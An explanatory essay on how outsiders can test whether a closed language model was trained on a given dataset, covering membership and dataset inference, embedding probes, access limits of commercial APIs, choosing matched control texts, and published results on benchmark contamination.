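# Testing whether a closed language model was trained on a given dataset: embedding probes and their limits

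## What is being asked, and what an outsider can observe

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next, given the text so far. Its developer trains it by running a very large body of text, the training corpus, through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve those estimates. Companies that sell such models rarely disclose the corpus. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) wrote that it can contain up to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and almost certainly includes copyrighted work, personal information and test questions from well-known benchmarks. Outsiders who want to know whether a closed corpus included a particular dataset must infer the answer from what they can observe of the model. One place to look is its embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent tokens and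 texts.

Suppose a researcher has published a benchmark of 1,000 mathematics questions with answers, and a new proprietary model gets 90% of them right. The researcher wants to know whether the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its questions were in the model's training corpus. A text in the corpus is a member, and any other text is a non-member. Membership inference tests whether a single question is a member. Dataset inference tests whether the developer used the benchmark as a whole, by pooling weak evidence from many questions. The pooled evidence can give a clear answer, provided that no other feature of the benchmark biases the results for all the questions in the same direction.

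Contamination matters most immediately because it can inflate benchmark scores. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite a 2024 experiment in which the accuracy of some popular models fell by as much as 13% on a new, unpublished imitation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also cite OpenAI's own check of GPT-3, which flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. OpenAI searched its training corpus for long runs of words that also appeared in the benchmarks, which an outsider cannot do without the corpus. A developer's promise to exclude a benchmark does not guarantee that the model never saw it, because people copy questions into forums, code repositories and derivative datasets, where a filter may miss them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, still treat benchmark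 scores as useful evidence that readers must interpret with contamination in mind.

Copyright holders have a similar question, with more money at stake. Shi and colleagues took 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection of pirated books, and tested 100 passages from each on a version of GPT-3. For nearly 90% of the books, the test classified more than half of the passages as part of the training data. The researchers call this strong evidence, and it probably is. However, they set their threshold by comparing books that ChatGPT had memorised with books first published in 2023, so part of the difference between those two groups may come from the books' age.

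Scientific claims can depend on a text's absence from the training corpus, as when a developer announces that a model found a proof by itself. Absence is harder to support than presence, because a text that left a very weak trace in the model looks much like one that was never in the corpus.

### Why exposure leaves a trace

A model's parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output. During training the software takes a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T and computes a loss, which measures how badly the current parameters predicted it:

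L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came next. The software then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of this step. After a step on one of the researcher's questions, the model gives a slightly higher probability to that exact wording. The trace of the question is this small shift, not a separately stored copy.

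Later training steps on other texts push the same parameters in other directions. A 100-token question makes up one part in 100 billion of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and a single appearance may leave very little trace. If the question appears on 200 web pages, training repeats roughly the same push 200 times. Shi and colleagues use earlier theory to describe this more precisely, with an upper bound on the difference between a model's outputs on a member and on a comparable non-member. The bound rises with the number of occurrences and the learning rate, and falls as the corpus grows.

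"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" describes an experiment in which LLaMA 7B, an already trained model, was trained for one more pass on ordinary web text with questions from public benchmarks inserted. Other questions from the same benchmarks were held back for comparison. The paper's detection method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text (the lowest 20%), on the theory that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. Success was measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the method reached 0.91 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.74 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. At a tenth of that learning rate, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.56. Questions were easier to detect when the training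 text contained extra copies of them.

Corpus size had a less consistent effect. News articles became harder to detect as the researchers added more news, as the theory predicts, but benchmark questions became easier to detect as they added more web text. They suggest that benchmark questions stand out among ordinary pages, and that models memorise outliers well. So a benchmark may leave a stronger trace than ordinary prose of the same length. The experimental conditions also favoured detection, because the main mixture held 27 million tokens instead of trillions, and the test came straight after training on the inserted questions. Results would probably be weaker for a question that appeared once, early in a full training run.

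### Three kinds of embedding

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. It might split the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." into six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop.

The model stores one learned vector, called a token embedding, for every entry in its vocabulary. The vector for "leaves" is the same in every sentence that contains the token. Because it reflects the combined effect of all the passages in the corpus that contained the token, it is poor evidence of whether the corpus included one ordinary sentence. It may be better evidence for a rare string that few sources use.

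The six token embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the vector each layer produces for each token is called a hidden state. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second operation transforms the result. By the middle of the stack, the vector for "leaves" reflects the ferry and differs from the vector for "leaves" in the sentence about autumn. A model with 80 layers computes 480 hidden states for these six tokens. Because hidden states depend on the exact context, they can in principle reflect a particular wording. The model uses the last hidden state to predict the next token.

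A text embedding represents a whole text as a single vector, and companies sell embeddings as a service. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, its smaller current model returns 1,536 numbers by default and its larger one 3,072, whether the customer submits six tokens or several thousand. The product is designed so that the distance between two vectors measures how related the texts are, so "The boat departs at midday" should be close to the ferry sentence.

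Embedding probes look for traces of a dataset in the vectors a model produces. Their central difficulty is that a vector may have the features a tester associates with training texts because the text was in the training corpus, because a near-duplicate was, or because the text is plain and easy to represent.

### AUC and the false-positive rate

Most probes give each text a score, with higher scores meant to indicate members. Suppose a tester scores ten texts whose status is already known. The five members get 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and the five non-members get 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

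AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Pairing each of the five members with each of the five non-members gives 25 pairs. The members with scores of 9 and 8 each outscore all five non-members, those with 6 and 5 each outscore four, and the one with 3 outscores three. The member therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.84.

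The tester also needs a threshold before accusing anyone. If the tester labels every text that scores 5 or more a member, the test catches four of the five members but wrongly flags one of the five non-members, which scored 7, for a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the observed rate to zero, but the test then catches only two members. Five non-members are also far too few to show that the true rate is zero, because a test with a true false-positive rate of 45% would flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

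For a whole dataset, the false-positive rate is how often the test reports inclusion when the developer did not use the dataset. The benchmark's author needs to know this rate because the accusation will name a company, and a high AUC on single texts does not guarantee that the rate is low. Shi and colleagues report both AUC and the share of members that a method catches when it wrongly flags 5% of non-members. On their collection of Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, meaning it ranked about 28% of member/non-member pairs in the wrong order. Even this AUC may overstate the method's accuracy, because all the members were old articles and all the non-members were new ones.

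### Levels of access

Which probes a tester can run depends on what the developer makes available. For embedding probes, it is more useful to ask which vectors the tester can obtain, and from which model, than to rely on the usual access categories, which are rather coarse. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, divide access into black-box (the tester can only send queries), grey-box (queries plus some knowledge of the training data) and white-box (everything, including the parameters and the full training data). They point out that someone who already has the training data does not need to infer membership.

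| Access | What the tester obtains | Embedding probes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Replies to prompts | None. The tester can only examine the text. |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for some tokens, often only those in the reply | None directly. Likelihood tests such as Min-K% Prob work if the service also scores text that the tester supplies. |
| An embedding service | One vector for each submitted text | Tests on text embeddings. The results concern the embedding model, which may differ from the chat model in its training data. |
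| A released tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | None on vectors. Unusual vocabulary entries can hint at the text behind the tokenizer. |
| Open weights from the same developer | Every parameter of a related model | Tests on that model's token embeddings and hidden states. Extending the result to the closed model takes a separate argument. |
| Full weights | Every parameter of the model in question | All of them, including classifiers on hidden states and comparison with a copy that the tester trains on the dataset. |

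"Weights" in the table means a model's parameters. A company may offer several levels of access at once. For example, it may sell text output and embeddings and publish a tokenizer, but withhold the weights of its main model.

The second row is easy to misread. Shi and colleagues describe their method as black-box, but they assume that the tester can compute token probabilities for any text. A chat service that returns probabilities only for its own replies does not meet that condition. Asking the model to copy out a benchmark question does not solve this, because the question is then in the prompt, which makes its words easy to predict whether or not the training corpus contained them.

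### What providers expose in late 2026

Access to probabilities has been shrinking. Google added log-probabilities to its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but later withdrew them from the next generation of models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer quotes an error message returned for log-probability requests to two preview models in the Gemini 3 series, which had accepted them until that day. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the service was working as intended and no longer returned log-probabilities for the 3.x models.

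OpenAI has also partly restricted access to log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the request for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Even where the option works, OpenAI describes it as attaching log-probabilities to the assistant's messages, so it covers the text the model writes but not the text the tester submits. Anthropic lets developers reach its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's models, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probability requests among those ignored on this route.

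Embedding services are easier to get. Google's *Embeddings* lists one model for text alone and a newer one, Gemini Embedding 2, that also takes images, audio and video. The newer model accepts up to 8,192 tokens and returns a vector of 128 to 3,072 numbers, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model*. OpenAI sells the two models described above, but warns that they lack knowledge of events after September 2021. If the researcher published the benchmark in 2024, vectors from these models are very unlikely to reflect it, even if GPT-6 was trained on it. Anthropic has no embedding model. Its *Embeddings* page refers customers to another company, Voyage AI, whose vectors are no evidence of what Claude was trained on.

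OpenAI also publishes its tokenizers in a library called tiktoken. *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, a Rust version of the library, lists one vocabulary for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 series, an older one for the current embedding models, and a third for the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For Claude, a tester can get token counts, which give the number of tokens in a text but don't reveal the vocabulary. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, used Anthropic's counting service to compare models and noted that the tokenizer appears to have changed with Claude Opus 4.7.

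The embedding probes with the best reported results work on hidden states, which a tester can compute only with the model's weights, and the developers of closed models withhold those weights. Wu and Cao consider full white-box access impractical for an outsider and suited mainly to a developer's own security checks. Researchers therefore build and score their probes on open models, and a good score there does not make a probe usable on a closed one. For GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's author can collect replies to prompts, text embeddings from an older, separate model, OpenAI's published vocabularies, and any measurement of gpt-oss, but none of these provides a vector from GPT-6 Astra itself.

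## Defining inclusion and choosing control texts

Before collecting these measurements, the benchmark's author needs to decide exactly what to accuse the company of. "They trained on my benchmark" can refer to at least six kinds of inclusion, and good evidence for one may do little to support another.

| Kind of inclusion | What the corpus contains | Easy to confuse with |
|---|---|---|
| The file itself | The dataset as its author published it | Copies of the questions on other websites |
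| The texts | The exact wording of the questions, from any source | Questions of the same kind by other writers |
| The answers | Questions together with their answers | Questions without answers |
| Paraphrases | The same problems in other words | Independent versions of a common problem |
| Translations | The questions in another language | Ordinary knowledge of the subject |
| A part | Some of the questions | The whole dataset |

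Disputes often depend on whether the model was trained on the dataset file itself or on copies of its texts from elsewhere. A web crawler may pick up 300 of the 1,000 questions from forum posts without anyone at the company having opened the file. An embedding probe cannot distinguish these cases, because it responds to a text's wording and content, which are the same on the forum and in the file. Only a feature unique to the file could distinguish them, such as the order of its entries or a random marker string that the author planted in it. Some texts may also be older than the benchmark. If the author took 200 of the questions from old olympiad papers, a model may have been trained on them from websites that predate the benchmark, so the author should leave those 200 out of the test.

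When the concern is an inflated score, it matters whether the training data included the answers as well as the questions. Training on the questions alone can make their wording familiar without teaching the model the answers. To support the stronger claim that the answers were included, a tester has to probe questions joined to their answers and use control texts that also have answers.

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) defines membership using a function b(x, x′), which equals 1 when the tester counts texts x and x′ as the same and 0 otherwise. A text x is a member if the corpus contains some x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1. The definition leaves the disputed part, the choice of b, to the tester. Setting b to 1 only for identical strings tests for exact copies, while also accepting paraphrases tests for indirect contamination as well.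 A dataset is fully contaminated if every text in it is a member, partially contaminated if at least one is, and clean if none is. Almost any popular benchmark is therefore partially contaminated, because one question in one blog post is enough. A claim of contamination would be more informative if it gave a rough share, such as "at least a fifth of the questions".

The choice of b also affects which tests can work, because existing tests respond mainly to exact wording. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took texts from the training corpus of some open models, replaced 5% of the tokens with similar ones, and scored the altered texts by their loss. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members as training texts, the test flagged only 2.5% of the altered arXiv papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The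 substitutions probably made the prose awkward, which raises the loss whether or not the original text was in the corpus.

### Equivalent problems in an open corpus

Outsiders can count paraphrases in a training corpus only if it is open. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of test questions. They count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This definition covers reworded questions and more general problems that the same algorithm solves.

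The researchers searched the training data for duplicates of the test questions in two stages. They first computed embeddings for about 260 GB of text, which included a 1% sample of the pretraining data (the huge body of general text used first in training) and all of the smaller datasets that teach the model to follow instructions. They ranked these texts by their cosine similarity to each test question. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. They then took 100 candidates per question from the top 0.1% of each training dataset. One language model judged whether each candidate duplicated the question, and a stronger one rechecked those it marked as duplicates.

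Every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the Olmo data, as did 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since corrected this error. These findings show that a benchmark can end up in a developer's corpus even when the developer filters its data and publishes it.

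Developers usually filter benchmarks out of training data by searching for shared runs of words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several such filters on the duplicates they had found. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, which looks for a shared string of 50 characters, removed 6.52% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%. A company can therefore truthfully say it filtered out MBPP even if it trained on an equivalent of every exercise.

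The researchers call their rates lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the first judge missed some duplicates they had identified by hand. But false duplicates could also inflate the rates. In the hand-checked sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. If 1% of such pairs got past both judges, checking 100 of them for each problem would give about 63% of problems at least one false duplicate. This casts some doubt on the CodeForces figure. It matters less for MBPP, where duplicates are so common that a random sample of 100 from the top 0.1% contained one for 99.6% of the exercises.

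A semantic duplicate is also almost no evidence that the developer used the benchmark. One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write without having heard of MBPP. Such a match is much more relevant to the claim that a benchmark score overstates what the model can do.

To measure that effect, the researchers split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. On MBPP, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the duplicated half and 9 points on the other, while semantic duplicates raised it by 2 and 7 points, respectively. Fine-tuning on corpus texts that were close to the test questions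 in embedding space but not duplicates brought no such gain.

Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, so the paper calls the generalisation shallow. The evidence for this on MuSR is thin, because Olmo 3 scores near chance on the related benchmark and a small improvement would be hard to detect. The training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Better reasoning examples produced larger gains, so part of the improvement probably came from Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning.

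A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplicates. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given test item. Training at that rate on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. The rate is realistic for one item, but the total is large, because four duplicates for each of 125 items make up 5% of 10,000 examples. The search had also found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that this kind of contamination can raise scores, but not how much it has raised those of any commercial model.

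For the mathematics benchmark, keeping half of the questions secret and comparing the model's accuracy on the two halves may not reveal contamination, because training on one half can raise accuracy on the other. Testing whether the published half was in the corpus requires comparing the model's familiarity with the texts rather than its accuracy on the questions.

### Translations and planted texts

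Translation removes the shared wording that most filters and tests depend on. Translated benchmarks are also common. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of their content, counting each dataset once per language, was translated from English. A corpus with no English copy of a benchmark may well contain a Hindi or Arabic one.

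Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested the effect of such a copy in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. They fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions mixed with Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions, then tested them in English. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all four models became more accurate as the share of translated test questions increased. From 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral, 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, 22.0% to 28.4% for Gemma and 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. Yet Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% Prob, had an AUC of only 0.33 to 0.44 on the English questions. Another test, which checks whether a model still picks an option's old position after the options are reordered, gave a clear signal for Llama and an inconsistent one for the others.

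The rise in accuracy is probably real, but its cause is less certain. None of the four conditions added Arabic questions unrelated to the test, so some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Gemma started below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests that it was still learning the format. Exposure had no consistent effect on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a supplied passage, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure. The AUCs below 0.5 are also odd, because a test with no information should score about 0.5. The two groups of texts may have differed in some way other than exposure.

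As an alternative, Abbas and colleagues propose measuring how often a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to a question asked in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen, this share rose from 9% without exposure to 80% at half exposure, but it rose only modestly for Mistral, which had the largest gain in accuracy. A model that knows the subject would also answer consistently, so the researchers present the measure as a diagnostic rather than a test of membership.

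*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can plant text in a training corpus can make membership tests give the wrong result, even when close paraphrases count as members.

### Why controls must come from the same distribution

With the claim settled, the author needs control texts. A probe might give the benchmark's questions an average score of 0.73, but the author can't interpret that score without knowing how comparable questions from outside the corpus score. The comparison is fair only if both groups are random draws from the same distribution, so that their scores would be similar on a model trained on neither. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows why with an extreme case. If every member starts with the same stock phrase and no non-member does, a program that searches for the phrase will identify members almost perfectly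 without using any model. A test that does use the model could succeed for the same reason, and nobody could tell from its AUC.

In real collections, members and non-members can differ in subtler ways than a stock phrase, most commonly in age. The easiest way to find texts a model cannot have seen is to take ones newer than the model, so old texts serve as members and new texts as non-members. But the two groups also differ in the events, people, products and words they mention, so a test may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones.

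Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how serious this problem is in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They took eight published collections used to evaluate membership tests and built a "blind" classifier for each, which never queries the model. Some of these classifiers look only for dates. Others are bag-of-words classifiers, which ignore word order and learn which words are more common among members. They trained the word-based classifiers on 80% of a collection and scored them on the rest. A blind classifier beat the best published result on all eight collections, six of which appear here.

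| Collection | Members and non-members | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2022 | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Older books that GPT-3 had memorised and books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, wide gap | All papers up to a cutoff and papers from the month after it | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
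| arXiv, narrow gap | Papers from February 2023 and March 2023 | Same | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books that joined the site before and after February 2019 | Same | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions and captions translated into English | Same | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts. Checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 identifies 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than any published test had identified. BookMIA contrasts memorised books with new ones, as Shi and colleagues did to choose the threshold for their copyright test. A classifier that uses only a list of words separates these two groups with an AUC of 0.914, or 0.803 when no author appears in both its training and test sets. These results weaken the evidence that GPT-3 was trained on most of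 the 100 books from Books3, though that finding may still be right.

Narrowing the gap in dates between members and controls helps but doesn't solve the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label for submissions to a computer vision conference, because GPT-4's release and the conference deadline both fell in March. Members and controls can also differ in ways other than age. The Gutenberg collection matched books by year of publication, but the site had changed the links in its prefaces from .htm to .html. Even using only the text of the books, a blind classifier identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. In LAION-MI, the translated captions lacked stray Russian letters and non-breaking spaces because the translation program does not produce them.

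Das and colleagues show that nobody can tell from these collections whether the published tests detect membership. Duan and colleagues come closer to an answer by running the same tests on the same model with two different sets of Wikipedia non-members. The model was the largest in the Pythia family of open models, which were trained on the Pile, a corpus with an official test set. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.517 with non-members from that test set and 0.719 with articles from August 2023 or later. The AUC of a test that compares the model's loss with a second model's loss rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model was unchanged, so the newer articles must account for most of the apparent success.

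Discarding control texts that resemble something in the corpus can distort the results in a similar way, even though a near-copy of a member is hardly a non-member. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the Pile, the AUC of Min-K% Prob on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. The filter had selected unusual papers, which are harder for any model to predict. Duan and colleagues warn against filtering in this way.

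Wang and colleagues explain how removing even plain duplicates can bias the comparison. If both copies of a rare document land in the training set, the developer's clean-up deletes one, but if both land in the test set, they both survive when the tester removes only test documents that match a training document. Rare documents therefore become more common among the non-members. They report that a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on one collection cleaned this way. Removing duplicates from the whole pool before dividing it at random avoids the problem. An outsider cannot do this with a company's corpus, but the benchmark's author can do it with the benchmark, by removing duplicates from the full set of questions, publishing a random part and keeping the rest private.

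### How single-text tests do on matched groups

When members and non-members are properly matched, most tests of single texts perform close to chance. In the main experiment by Duan and colleagues, five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters had AUCs below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code, where the best reached 0.72. The researchers attribute this to training in one pass through a huge corpus, which leaves only a faint trace of each text, and to the wording that ordinary texts share. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia and arXiv non-members also occurred in the Pile.

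Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with an even cleaner split. The developers of Pythia shuffled their training data and saved copies of the model during training. For each such copy, the texts it has already processed are members and the texts still to come are non-members, so the shuffle alone determines which group a text falls into. Blind classifiers got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on these groups, as expected from a fair split. Six published tests, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, got between 0.487 and 0.513. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error was about 0.013, so these results rule out a strong signal but not a very weak one. A weak signal could still be useful, because Puerto, Gubri and colleagues found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that the same kind of evidence works when a tester pools it over many documents.

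Failure at this level could mean that the trace is missing or that the tests are too crude to find it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) settled much of this with a far stronger test, called LiRA. Each attack used 128 reference models, each trained on a different random half of a large pool of web text. About half of the reference models had therefore trained on any given text, which gives two sets of losses for that text, one from models that trained on it and one from models that did not. LiRA checks which set the target model's loss fits better. Each text serves as its own control, so it does not matter whether the text is easy or hard to predict.

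LiRA clearly beats guessing, but not by much. For models trained for one pass over their data, the AUC was 0.699 at 85 million parameters and 0.553 at about a billion, with no steady trend in between. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members were not members. Texts were considerably easier to detect when the model trained on them more than once. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model made two passes over half of the data instead of one pass over all of it, and it reached 0.797 in another model after ten passes.

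The evidence has changed since 2024. A single text usually does leave a faint trace, but finding it took reference models of the same design as the target, trained on text from the same pool. No outsider can train such models for GPT-6 Astra. Hayes and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting.

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the tests. They checked three experimentally: that a model gives higher probabilities to texts it has seen, that it can reproduce their tokens, and that its predictions vary less on them. They compared up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each of several sources. None of the three assumptions held up on pretraining data. The average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 on the sources they highlight, and the best single measure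 reached only 0.59.

Results on fine-tuning data were more mixed. On one medical dataset, the average probability of a text's first 200 tokens separated seen from unseen texts with an AUC of 0.994, and low variation reached about 0.93. The ability to reproduce tokens did no better than guessing on that dataset. On another medical dataset, all three assumptions gave weak results. These findings matter for benchmarks because a benchmark can enter a model in later training stages, as ZebraLogic did in Olmo 3. A test that fails on books from the pretraining data might still work on a benchmark that a developer used for fine-tuning.

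Earlier studies had already found failures in three more of the eight assumptions: that a model gives a seen text a much higher probability than a slightly altered copy, that it gives the text a much higher probability than a second model does, and that it will reproduce a dataset's entries when given the dataset's name. Nobody has properly checked the remaining two: that a model can fill in the key details of a text it has seen, and that its accuracy drops when someone alters a familiar question. Both are hard to test in general because the texts need special preparation.

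Fu and colleagues also took the seen texts from one source and the unseen texts from another. The AUC was high when the seen texts came from a source that is easy to predict, and low when they came from a difficult one, so the test mostly measured the difference between the sources. If the benchmark's author compared plainly worded questions with harder controls, the test could produce a convincing result against a company that had never used the questions.

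### A checklist for the controls

1. Match the controls to the dataset by source, date, length and topic. The best controls are questions that the author withheld at random from the same pool before publication. Failing that, the author can ask the same writers for new questions on the same topics, and should expect small differences to remain. Mathematics questions carry fewer marks of their date than news does, which helps. The format should be identical down to punctuation and file conversion, given what a change from .htm to .html did to the Gutenberg collection. Questions that a model writes to order may carry marks of their own, as the translated captions in LAION-MI did.

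2. Run a text-only classifier on the two groups. It should include a bag-of-words version and, because the probe itself uses embeddings, a version that works on embeddings from an unrelated model. Both should have an AUC close to 0.5. The sample has to be large enough for this to mean something: with 200 texts in each group the standard error is about 0.03, so an AUC of 0.55 could easily be chance. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the author should find better controls. It is not enough for the probe to beat the classifier, because the probe may only be better at exploiting the same difference.

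3. Run the probe on a control model, one that cannot have trained on the dataset because its developer finished it before the dataset existed. If the control model also gives the benchmark higher scores than the controls, the cause lies in the texts. For a benchmark from 2024, OpenAI's embedding models could serve as controls for a newer embedding service, since their knowledge ends in September 2021. The choice is harder than it sounds. Duan and colleagues tried a range of second models and found that most worked poorly as a reference. A much weaker model may also find both groups equally difficult and so hide a real difference between them. Several control models of different strengths are safer than one.

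4. Fix the threshold before looking at the result, and set it for a low false-positive rate. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use a formula for the share of accusations that are correct: p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR). Here p is the share of tested texts that really are members, TPR is the share of members that the test catches, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Their review concerns classifiers, not language models, but the arithmetic is the same. Take the best published result on WikiMIA at face value, with 43.2% of members caught at a 5% false-positive rate. If one tested text in ten is a member, only 49% of the accusations are correct. Fixing the threshold also means fixing the probe, the layer and the score in advance. An author who tries 20 independent variants, each with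 a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance that at least one of them will accuse a company that never used the dataset.

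## Probing the vectors returned by an embedding service

When a company withholds its chat model's weights, the benchmark's author can run an embedding probe only by sending texts to the company's embedding service, if it has one, and looking for traces of the benchmark in the returned vectors. The author has to build a score from these vectors, usually by measuring how close two of them are.

Which distances are worth measuring depends on how developers train these models. A common method uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two neighbouring sentences. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, give the usual objective for a pair (a, b), which is to make this probability as large as possible:

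P(b | a) = exp(s(a, b)) / [exp(s(a, b)) + Σ exp(s(a, x))]

Here s is the similarity of two vectors (their dot product), and the sum runs over unrelated texts x. If a question's similarity to its own answer is 2 and its similarity to each of three unrelated answers is 0, the probability is 0.71. Raising the first similarity to 3 increases the probability to 0.87. Each training step on a pair therefore pulls its two vectors together and pushes unrelated vectors away.

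The same training steps also teach the model to match questions with answers in general, so pairs it has never seen end up close together too, as the developer intends. Only closeness beyond that of comparable new pairs could indicate that a pair was in the training data.

### Similarity between paired texts

Song and Raghunathan looked for this extra closeness in two small sentence-embedding models. They trained the models on 40 million sentences from half of the 14,000 books in BookCorpus and used the other half as non-members. They scored each pair of neighbouring sentences by the similarity of their vectors. They report results as an advantage, which is the share of members that a test flags minus the share of non-members that it flags, so guessing scores 0. The advantage for single pairs stayed below 0.1, however rare the words were.

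The test worked better on whole books. The researchers averaged the similarity over all the neighbouring sentences in a book and learned a similarity score from examples whose membership they knew. With both changes, the advantage reached 0.3 for books with unusual vocabulary. A test that flags 50% of the member books and 20% of the others has an advantage of 0.3, which is too weak to justify accusing a company. But the improvement suggests that pooling helps here, as it does with likelihood tests, and a benchmark of 1,000 question-answer pairs gives the author many examples to pool.

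Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, got much better results by working out in advance which distances to check. They tested Word2Vec, an older type of model that stores one fixed vector for each word. They trained many copies, called shadow models, some with a particular set of emails in the training data and some without. In every copy, they measured the distance between the vectors for each pair of adjacent words in those emails. They then used a regression to pick at most 50 word pairs whose distances best separated the two groups. To test a new model, an attacker needs to look up only the words in those pairs.

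The attack was right about 90% of the time on models trained on 10,000 emails from Enron, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy levelled off at around 200 shadow models. It could succeed even when the set was a single email, and it also worked when the shadow models used another company's emails, provided there were enough of them.

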